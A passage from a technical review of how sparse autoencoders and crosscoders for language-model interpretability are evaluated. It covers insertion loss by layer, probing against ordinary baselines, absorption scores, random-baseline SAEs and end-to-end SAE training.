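$$R(h_{G^\star}) + \epsilon_{\mathrm{loss}} \approx 2R(h_{G^\star}) - R(M)$$

With an original loss of 5.29 bits and no support mismatch, this stays below 16.97 if the loss after insertion is below about 11.1 bits, so an SAE could more than double the loss and still pass, given enough test data.

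At layer 20, for example, inserting the reconstruction raised the loss from 5.29 to 8.73 bits, so the geometric mean of the smoothed probability given to the true token fell by a factor of about 11. The most probable token stayed the same only 36% of the time, but the certificate was still non-vacuous.

Testing the original model directly on the same 10,000 sequences bounds its loss at 5.50 bits, much tighter than the certificate's 7.92. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and present the certificate as a test of the SAE. The certificate covers only text from the same source as the test data. It remained non-vacuous when they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but not for sequences of entirely random tokens.

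It does not show that the latents are interpretable either. In one control, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the values in each code but used a fixed random shuffle to reassign them to different latents. The loss gap grew substantially in all three models, so the decoder directions matter as well as the sparsity. But they point out that shuffling might also widen the gap for a dictionary that nobody could interpret.

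They also report a stricter certificate, which holds for every possible pool of the same size. This is not statistically necessary because the pool is fixed before testing, and it can greatly increase the amount of data needed. At layer 20, the stricter certificate first became non-vacuous at 450,000 sequences. About 300 sequences would be enough under the basic certificate's formula if the measured averages stayed the same.

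### Damage by layer in Llama-3-8B

The most striking results come from inserting SAEs one at a time at eight layers of Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the value that the certificate would approach with unlimited test data.

| Layer | Loss after insertion (bits) | Output KL (bits) | Top-1 agreement | Limit of certificate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.72 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.15 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
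| 12 | 12.13 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

With the SAE inserted at layer 4 or 8, the model's loss is close to that of a uniform guess. No amount of test data would produce a non-vacuous certificate for layers 4, 8 and 12. Layer 16 also fails, but only because of its 5.2% support mismatch. Without the mismatch, the limit would be 16.17 bits, just low enough to pass. More calibration text might reduce the mismatch enough for layer 16 to pass, since an eightfold increase at layer 30 cut the mismatch there from 24.7% to 0.3%.

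Multiple-choice tests show a similar pattern. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage, the intact model scored 63.4%. With the SAE at layer 4, it scored 27.3%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. With the SAE at layer 30, it scored 58.2%. The trend is not perfectly regular, since on WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun-like blank refers to, the model did better with the SAE at layer 24 than at layer 30.

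#### Local error and amplification

An SAE at an early layer could do more damage than one at a late layer because its reconstructions are worse or because more layers process the error afterwards. Each later layer computes its contribution from an input that already contains the error, and that contribution may add to the error. If every layer increased the length of the error by 10%, the 27 layers after layer 4 would make it about 13 times as long, while the single layer after layer 30 would make it 10% longer.

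Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal separated the local error from its amplification by later layers. They ran the original activation and its reconstruction through the same number of further layers, $h$, and measured the KL divergence between the results, treated as probability distributions. The divergence at $h = 0$ or $h = 1$ mainly reflects the local error, and its growth as $h$ increases reflects amplification.

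When reconstructions were inserted at layers 4 and 8, the error was noticeable from the start and grew sharply within one or two layers, eventually exceeding 11 bits. At layers 12, 16 and 20, the initial error was smaller but still built up over many layers. At layers 24, 28 and 30, it started low and grew little. The number of remaining layers cannot be the only cause, because the divergence after the same few layers differed between insertion points. The late layers therefore seem to benefit from both better reconstructions and weaker amplification.

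The evidence for amplification within each run is stronger than the comparison of local errors between layers. Computing KL at a middle layer requires turning its activation into a probability distribution, usually by applying the model's output layer early. The output layer was trained only on final activations, so the same KL may represent different amounts of error at layers 4 and 24.

In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the basic certificates for layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 were similar, so an SAE at an early layer does not always cause a collapse. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so amplification has fewer layers in which to occur, but its SAEs also differed in how they chose their active latents.

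### Whether the imposed TopK rule explains the collapse

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 largest latents on each token for every SAE, whatever rule its makers had used. EleutherAI had trained the Llama SAEs to use 192 latents per token, so this removed two thirds of the latents they would normally have used. The Llama results in the table may therefore be considerably worse than what the same SAEs achieve at $k = 192$.

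The GPT-2 SAEs probably lost much less. They have a ReLU design with 24,576 latents, and the open GPT-2 SAE of about that width in Ayonrinde and colleagues' example had an L0 of 65. If the SAEs in the certification study were similar, a limit of 64 would remove few latents on a typical token. The difference between the two models could then be partly due to heavier pruning of the other model's SAEs.

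The limit was the same at every layer of Llama, so it could explain the trend only if pruning does more harm at early layers, for instance because the latents ranked 65th to 192nd matter more there. The study did not test this directly, because it varied $k$ for Llama only at layer 30. At that layer, the number of sequences needed for the stricter certificate fell from about 774,000 at $k = 16$ to 61,000 at 32, 5,000 at 64 and 1,000 at 128. Part of that improvement may come from changes in the pool, but the drop shows that results for this family of SAEs are sensitive to $k$.

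Pruning could also affect the measured amplification. Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2 that KL stays low for small errors and rises once the errors exceed a certain length. If Llama behaves similarly, an error might have little effect on later layers at $k = 192$ but be large enough at $k = 64$ to cause a collapse.

SAEs that run under their own activation rule still show some weakness in early layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Inserting reconstructions into the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B did little damage at the first two layers, the most at layers 2 to 4 (counting from 0), and gradually less after that. An imposed TopK rule cannot be the cause of this pattern. But damage does not simply fall with depth, since it was small at the first two layers.

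On this evidence, the restriction to 64 latents probably exaggerates the collapse in Llama, but a real difference between layers probably remains. Running the layer 4 SAE at $k = 192$ would test both claims.

### Results from a released suite

Several groups have published suites of SAEs that cover many layers of a model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, for example, covers the Gemma 3 models. The Qwen3 suite that He and colleagues describe has SAEs for the residual stream, feed-forward output and attention output of every layer in the 1.7B and 4B models. Researchers can use such suites to compare many SAEs trained with the same method.

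In the Qwen3-1.7B residual stream, explained variance was high even at layers 2 to 4, where inserting reconstructions did the most damage. He and colleagues suggest that features mix more strongly at these layers. Alternatively, the activations may vary more there, which would keep explained variance high even if the errors were large. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* gives this explanation for the high explained variance it reports in a larger model.

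Explained variance was also a poor guide to the effect of L0. He et al. trained SAEs with target L0 values of 80 and 160. Averaged over layers, the higher target hardly changed explained variance but generally reduced the extra loss caused by inserting the reconstructions. The additional latents seem to restore parts of the activation that account for little variance but are useful to later layers.

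Wider SAEs did not always help. For attention outputs, inserting SAEs with about 65,000 latents gave less stable results than inserting SAEs with about 16,000 at the same L0. He and colleagues suspect feature splitting and absorption, but neither has to change the reconstruction, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The wider SAEs must also have reconstructed some layers worse. At layer 2, for example, the wider SAE had unusually low explained variance.

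### When insertion improves the result

So far, inserting an SAE has made the model worse, but *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found an exception in diffusion language models. An ordinary language model predicts text from left to right. A diffusion language model learns to predict randomly masked tokens from the tokens around them, then generates text by starting with masked tokens and filling them in over several rounds.

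The study trained TopK SAEs on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. At early layers of both diffusion models, inserting an SAE with a low L0 sometimes reduced the loss on masked tokens. This effect was absent or much weaker in the ordinary models.

A perfect reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so a lower loss does not mean that the reconstruction was more faithful. In LLaDA, the change in loss generally moved towards zero as L0 increased. The sparsest SAEs changed the model's predictions more, and those changes happened to lower the loss. Inserting a reconstruction cannot lower the expected loss on text that follows the model's own probabilities. Apart from sampling noise, it can therefore lower the loss only where the model's original probabilities did not match the distribution of the test text.

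LLaDA also reverses the pattern that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found in Llama, because very sparse SAEs disturbed LLaDA's deeper layers more than its early ones. The LLaDA SAEs ran at the sparsity they were trained for. The result is further evidence that early layers are not always the most fragile.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether SAEs remain compatible with a slightly changed model by inserting SAEs trained on the base version of Dream into its instruction-tuned version. At five of the six layers tested, these SAEs changed the loss by almost the same amount as SAEs trained on the tuned model itself. At layer 27, the deepest, the base-trained SAEs raised the loss much more when the model was following instructions.

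#### Squared error in 48 crosscoders

A similar problem affects a result on crosscoders, which are related to SAEs but are used to find what two models have in common and where they differ. A crosscoder encodes the activations of both models into one shared sparse code, with a separate decoder direction for each model. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders on Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it that had learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to call external tools.

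Inserting a crosscoder's reconstructions into the tool-using model raised the share of 100 prompts on which the model named a suitable tool from 19% to an average of 50.1%. The share rose with all 48 crosscoders. The correlation between a crosscoder's squared error in training and the size of this gain was only 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.36.

Shportko and colleagues conclude that lower squared error does not reliably predict better behaviour, and suggest that sparsity may remove irrelevant parts of the activation while keeping those needed for tool use. The data rule out a strong linear relationship in this sweep. Measurement noise is not the main reason for the low correlation. A score near 50% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 points, and the gains had a standard deviation of 9.7 points, so noise would account for about a quarter of their variance.

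The correlation is weaker evidence about compatibility with the frozen network. A perfect reconstruction would have left the score at 19%, so a large gain is a sign that the crosscoder changed the model's behaviour. Testing whether squared error predicts fidelity would require correlating it with the size of that change, measured for instance by output KL. Squared error also varied little between the crosscoders (mean 0.031, standard deviation 0.007 to 0.010 within each type), and it was computed over both models' activations, although the test used only one model at a time.

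The base model also improved, from 0% to 6.8%, without further training. This would be odd with an ordinary SAE, which is trained only on the activations of the model it is inserted into. A crosscoder is trained on activations from both models, so its reconstruction of one model's activations can contain patterns it learned from the other.

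## What probes recover from reconstructions and from a few latents

Insertion tests whether later layers can work with a reconstruction. Probes test whether a newly trained classifier can still find a labelled concept, either in the reconstruction or in the SAE's code. A probe on a few latents can score badly because the SAE lost the concept or because the SAE spread it out. To separate these losses, write $A_{\text{act}}$ for the accuracy of a probe on the original activation, $A_{\text{code}}$ for one on the full code and $A_k$ for one on $k$ latents. Then

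$$A_{\text{act}} - A_k = \underbrace{(A_{\text{act}} - A_{\text{code}})}_{\text{cost of encoding}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{code}} - A_k)}_{\text{cost of selection}}$$

If a probe for French scores 0.95 on the activation, 0.90 on the full code and 0.72 on the best single latent, encoding lowers the score by 0.05, which is evidence about information preservation, and selecting one latent lowers it by another 0.18, which is evidence about concentration. Many studies report only $A_{\text{act}}$ and $A_k$, so the two drops can't be separated.

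### SAE probes against ordinary probes

The largest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), has this problem. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used the activation of the last token in each text, mainly from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes are logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differ most between the two classes. On the original activations they trained five kinds of probe: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

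For each dataset, the method with the best validation score was selected and its test score recorded, as if by a researcher who cannot look at the test data. This was done with the five ordinary methods, then again with SAE probes included. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding a method can lower the average because a method sometimes scores best on validation data by luck.

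Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data are poor, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these settings.

It is unclear how much of this loss comes from encoding, because the probes used at most 128 of the SAEs' 16,000 to one million latents. SAE probes did better with larger $k$, and since changing $k$ doesn't change the SAE, that gain must come from losing less in selection. They also did better with a higher L0, which could reduce either loss. In another 2025 study, Gallifant and colleagues used the full code and beat ordinary probes on safety-related datasets, but they also combined information from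 several tokens, while their ordinary probes used only one. Deshpande's probes on Pythia, covered in a later section, give more direct evidence about the reconstruction.

#### A baseline that was too weak

In 2024 Bricken and colleagues reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. They took the maximum of each latent over all the tokens of a text, and for the baseline they did the same with each coordinate of the activation. This is unfair to the baseline, because the coordinate axes of the residual stream are arbitrary and the maximum along one of them means little.

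Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a better multi-token baseline, which learns which tokens to attend to:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation of token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ is an ordinary linear probe. Last-token SAE probes had beaten last-token baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking maxima over tokens raised the SAE win rate to 19.6%, but it fell by more than half, to 8.7%, when the baselines included the probe above, which also uses every token. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper gives the number of datasets as 60.

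#### Shifted data

A probe may score well on text like its training data but fail on other text. On eight test sets that changed the language, altered names or introduced other shifts, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression on the activations.

One task is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, automatically labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the SAE the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. Relying on the label would therefore mean mistaking a detector of the English phrase for a detector of the concept.

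They also asked a language model to rank eight latents per task by relevance, and dropped the less relevant ones. Keeping one latent instead of eight raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. Both gains were much smaller than the drop the shift had caused. The main problem was that even the relevant latents were too narrow, rather than that irrelevant ones were included.

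Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025 in a post titled *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differ in kind from the training prompts, and SAEs underperformed. The task has an obvious practical use, but the post deserves less weight than the study of 113 datasets because it collects informal findings that the team did not consider suitable for a paper.

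#### What the negative results leave open

Defenders of SAEs can reply that probing is the wrong use for them. Peng and colleagues defend SAEs as tools for discovering concepts, and a probing test that starts from a labelled concept cannot measure how well a method finds unlabelled ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for such benefits. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they found a latent that often fired on ungrammatical sentences labelled grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the original label 25% of the time. On these disputed sentences, the single latent matched the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression on the activations. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse on the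 undisputed sentences. The researchers could also find the wrong labels by inspecting the sentences that logistic regression classified differently from their labels.

They also caution that their test may be limited, because even a code made of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage over a linear probe on the activation. Failing to beat linear probes would then be weak evidence about whether latents match features. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they call it reasonable to keep working on more ambitious forms of SAE, as long as nobody mistakes this for a belief that current SAEs are great.

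### How probe scores change with L0 and width

The drop in probe performance from selecting only a few latents is easier to study by comparing many SAEs for the same model. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. SAEBench's probing test, one of its eight measures, has 35 yes-or-no tasks covering professions, product categories, sentiment, human languages, programming languages and news topics.

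Another of the eight, spurious correlation removal, is a harder test of concentration. A probe needs only one good latent to detect a concept, even if fifty others also carry it. Removing the concept requires finding all of them. In one version of the test, the training data contain only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier for profession also learns to use gender. The researchers set the latents most relevant to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

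$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 and the ideal is 0.95, the score is 0.43. The test adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activation, so any gender information that the SAE failed to encode also survives the removal.

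The main trends for Gemma 2 2B were as follows.

| Measure | As L0 rises | As the number of latents rises |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered after insertion | improves | improves |
| Absorption | decreases | increases for most designs |
| Probe on one latent | tends to be best at moderate L0 | changes little |
| Spurious correlation removal | tends to be best at moderate L0 | gets worse for most designs |
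| Automated interpretability | often gets worse | improves |

Raising L0 and adding latents both improved reconstruction, but absorption fell with a higher L0 and rose with more latents. Good reconstruction therefore does not by itself cause poor concentration. A comparison that varies only the width could suggest that reconstruction and concentration conflict, while a comparison over L0 would not.

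Undertraining may confound the trend with width, because Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens and the widest ones may have been furthest from their final quality. They suspect feature splitting instead, because a wider SAE can divide one concept among more latents. The openly available Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to a million latents, also show better reconstruction and worse absorption as width increases.

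Reconstruction quality also predicted the other measures poorly across SAE designs. ReLU SAEs recovered the least loss, but the widest ones, at L0 above 200, had the best one-latent probe scores of all. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than SAEs trained with p-annealing, a variant of the sparsity penalty, but had more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs (covered in a later section) did well on concentration despite slightly worse reconstruction.

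The probe scores varied little across designs, widths or sparsities. One reason may be that a probe on one latent measures the best detector in a large collection, so a code can be badly arranged in most places and still score well. The absorption score measures a specific kind of bad arrangement.

### First letters and the absorption score

A word's first letter is a convenient concept for this purpose because anyone can label the whole vocabulary without error. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with the first letter T, followed by a new word. They trained one linear probe per letter on the residual-stream activations at the new word. For each letter, they also found the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe.

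They compared these by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of firings that are correct):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The animal latent from the earlier example has perfect precision and 70% recall, which gives it an F1 of 0.82. None of the openly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had latents that matched the linear probes on F1.

One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S and had an F1 of 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", which the model could spell and the linear probe could classify. A different latent, specific to that word, fired instead. Its decoder column had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But the second latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

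To count such cases, Karvonen and colleagues first choose a letter's main latents. They start with the best single latent and add another only if it raises the F1 of the probe by more than 0.03. A concept divided among a few large latents therefore doesn't count as absorbed, while a latent for one word is too narrow to join the main group. For each token that the linear probe classifies correctly, they then measure how much of the letter direction comes from other latents:

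$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is a latent's value, $d_i$ its decoder column, and $p$ the direction of the letter probe. If the main S latent, which would normally contribute $1 \times 0.6$, contributes nothing and the "short" latent contributes $5 \times 0.12 = 0.6$ instead, the score for "short" is $0.6/(0.6 + 0) = 1$. A token scores zero if the main latents already supply the full amount found in the activation. The SAE's absorption score is the average over these tokens.

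The score can also count contributions that are not absorption. With the published settings, any positive contribution from a latent outside the main group counts, however small. Suppose the activation contains 0.6 of the S direction, the main latent supplies 0.55, and ten unrelated latents each add 0.01 because their directions overlap slightly with $p$. The score is $0.1/0.65 \approx 0.15$, although no latent has taken over the concept. The average is also over the vocabulary rather than ordinary text, so a miss on a common word counts as much as a miss on a rare one.

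Chanin and colleagues used an earlier measure that also required evidence of an effect on the model's spelling. This measure works only in early and middle layers, because later layers no longer use the word's own position once the model has moved the information to the end of the prompt. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of openly available ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs absorbed more, as the theory of nested features predicts.

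The L0 with the best first-letter detectors differed from the L0 with the least absorption. First-letter latents in low-L0 SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in high-L0 SAEs caught more of the right words but also fired on many wrong ones. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these values as optimal because results varied by letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probes on a few latents did best near an L0 of 200 in the same model, so the best L0 also depends on the concepts tested.

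### SAEs with random parts

Low scores may mean that a concept is spread out, but do high scores mean that the SAE learned something? Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. They built three such baselines:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, every decoder column keeps its random starting direction, while the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, each decoder column may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely.
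- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder rows stay random, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). However, these figures come from different baselines. For BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages over three training runs were:

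| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but was far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but was clearly behind on probing.

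"Match" also overstates the probing results. Across three layers in two models, and with two ways of choosing the random values, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons using one latent. Three training runs per SAE are too few to treat the other nine as ties. With five latents, the gaps grew at layer 12. After 0.5 is subtracted for guessing, the frozen-decoder SAE's score was 85% of the trained SAE's, and the other two scored about two thirds as much as the trained SAE.

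#### How random the baselines are

A probe on latents uses the latents' values, not the decoder. In the frozen-decoder SAE, a trained encoder computes those values, so the SAE has learned when each latent should fire. Its good probe score therefore does not show that random latents detect concepts.

The soft-frozen SAE has even more freedom. A column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a column that reaches 0.6 with a real feature has learned a great deal about it. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a column has practically no chance of reaching 0.8 with a given feature, but 0.8 is a very strict threshold. When they raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction to 0.95,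 which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a perpendicular direction, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-latent probe score from 0.659 to 0.637.

Only the frozen encoder comes close to using random detectors. Its score of 0.638 is about the same as the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues measured for single coordinates of the activation at this layer. Raw coordinates and a fully trained SAE thus differ by only about 0.07, so scores of 0.69 and 0.72 are bound to look similar. Korznikov and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.026 for the trained SAE over three training runs, which is nearly as large as the 0.03 difference between those two scores.

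#### Interpretability and editing

For the interpretability score, one language model wrote a short description of a latent from the texts that activated it most. A second model then used the description to guess which of 100 new texts activated the latent, as half of them did. The soft-frozen SAE scored nearly as well as the trained one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so this measure does distinguish trained detectors from random ones.

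The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, it copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5 because it preserves every fact, including the target. At layer 19, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored 0.491 to 0.509. These scores are all close to 0.5, so their similarity shows only that editing worked with none of them.

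At layer 12 the trained and soft-frozen SAEs both scored well above 0.5, so that match is more meaningful. But the test copies latents using a mask trained on 7,000 examples, and the mask may include many latents, so the test does not require the SAE to represent "country" in only a few.

#### Whether the metrics or the SAEs are at fault

The results mostly discredit interpreting a single score without a baseline. A probe accuracy of 0.72 is weaker evidence of learned concepts than it seems, because random encoder rows reach 0.64. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap for each measure.

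A fully trained JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, when most of its decoder columns were still close to their random starting directions. Its final explained variance was 0.86, so most of the gain in reconstruction required little change in the direction of most columns. This is another reason not to infer good features from good reconstruction.

Sparse probing can detect whether there was anything to learn in the activations, even if it is too coarse to rank good SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights. Probes on a few latents did significantly better on the trained model than on the random copy, where they did about as well as, or worse than, probes on raw coordinates.

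### Readable concepts and used concepts

The same experiment shows that probes can recover information a model does not use. Probes on the full activations of the trained Pythia-1B had an accuracy of 94%, and probes on the random copy reached 84%. A network with random weights has learned nothing about professions or news topics and cannot be using them to predict text. But its activations still depend on which words the text contains, and words such as "surgeon" and "hospital" are enough for a probe to identify the profession or topic. A high probe score on a reconstruction therefore shows that the information survived, but not that the model used it.

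Single latents can mislead in the same way. In the 113 datasets, the best latent for recognising headlines from the Obama years had an AUC of 0.78, but according to its description it responds to strings of numbers. Another latent distinguished human text from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 and fired mainly on punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues traced this to the dataset, where the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop. A probing benchmark would count both latents as successes, although neither represents the concept in the label.

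Finding out whether the model uses a latent requires changing it and observing the output. For the word "short", Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's preference for the right first letter over the wrong ones. The latent specific to "short" had by far the largest effect, so the model used the S direction that this latent carried. A probe restricted to the main S latent would have missed this contribution. The experiment does not test compatibility with the frozen network, because the reconstruction error was added back so that the model's output stayed the same until a latent was set to zero.

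## Training on the model's output, or adapting the model

The standard loss does not measure how later layers use a reconstruction, so SAEs often work poorly with frozen networks. Researchers have tried to improve this by training the SAE on how its reconstructions affect the frozen network's output, or by keeping the SAE fixed and adapting the network's weights to it.

### End-to-end training on GPT-2 small

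Braun and colleagues introduced the first approach in 2024 and called it end-to-end training. They kept the weights of GPT-2 small fixed and trained ReLU SAEs with three different losses:

- Local training uses the standard loss, squared error plus an L1 penalty.
- Output-only training replaces the squared error with output KL. At each step, the program measures the output KL after insertion and sends its gradient back through the frozen layers to the SAE. No term compares the reconstruction with the activation.
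- Downstream training adds the squared error at every later layer to the output-only loss.

The downstream loss, for an SAE at layer $\ell$ of a model with $N$ layers, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL} + \phi\,\lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{N-\ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{N-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $a^{(k)}$ is the intact model's activation at layer $k$, $\hat{a}^{(k)}$ is the activation at the same layer after the SAE is inserted, and $\phi$ and $\beta$ are constants. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so this loss does not penalise reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer either.

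Each SAE had 46,080 latents and was trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. For the residual stream entering layer 6 (counting from 0), Braun and colleagues picked three SAEs that raised the model's loss by similar amounts.

| Training | L0 | Latents that ever fire | Rise in loss | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 4 h 45 min |
| Output-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 11 h 20 min |
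| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 11 h 24 min |

The output-only SAE raised the loss by as little as the local SAE did, while using only 40% as many active latents. When both had an L0 of about 40, the local SAE raised the loss by 0.228 and the output-only SAE by 0.099. Both kinds of end-to-end SAE also did better than local SAEs at layers 2 and 10.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training, because every step runs the language model and differentiates through it. The extra computation does not explain the improvement, since doubling the local SAEs' training text or giving them two thirds more latents made no noticeable difference.

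### A different route to the same output

The output-only SAE was the one that, as mentioned earlier, left later activations much further from the originals than the local SAE did.

Part of the difference comes from the length of the reconstructions. At layer 6, output-only reconstructions had on average 31% of the original activation's length, compared with 92% for the local SAE. (These figures leave out the first token of each text, whose activations are unusually large.) Such short reconstructions can still produce good output because GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it. But the vectors that later layers add do not shrink with the reconstruction. If an activation has length 100 and the next layer adds a vector of length 20, the addition is a fifth as long as the stream, but if the stream has shrunk to 31, the same addition is almost two thirds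 as long. Rescaling the activations before comparing them improved the match a lot, but the output-only SAE still did worse than the local one.

Output-only SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different latents, while local SAEs learned similar ones. Many different dictionaries can apparently produce almost the same output, and the output-only loss does not favour the one that matches the model's own features.

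The downstream terms fixed most of this. Errors at later layers fell to almost the local SAE's level, and the latents were again similar across seeds. The SAE still needed only about half as many active latents as the local one, but its reconstructions at its own layer remained poor, with 56% of the original length.

Some of what a downstream SAE omits seems to be unimportant to the model. At layer 10, a plot of decoder columns showed a cluster with 593 latents from the local SAE and only two from the downstream SAE. The columns in this cluster point away from the first principal direction of the activations. At positions after the first token, the downstream SAE reconstructed this direction badly, with a correlation of only 0.26 between the original and reconstructed strengths. Braun and colleagues replaced the model's values along this direction with values from other texts. The resulting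 output KL was only 0.01, the lowest among the 30 largest principal directions. The local SAE thus used hundreds of latents partly to represent a direction with high variance but little effect on the output. A readout along that direction would recover more from the local SAE, although a refitted readout might find the same information elsewhere in the downstream SAE's reconstructions.

*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) reports a more extreme gap between reconstruction and behaviour. In tests on seven models, sparse sets of coordinates carried over from earlier training checkpoints reduced the final model's accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points, even though their NMSE was 1.006. That is slightly worse than the NMSE of 1 that would result from always outputting the average activation (or zeros, if the error is normalised by the activations'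 squared size).

### The Goodhart objection

End-to-end training optimises almost the same quantity that researchers had used to judge SAEs, the rise in loss. This invites an objection based on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Braun and colleagues reply that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly.

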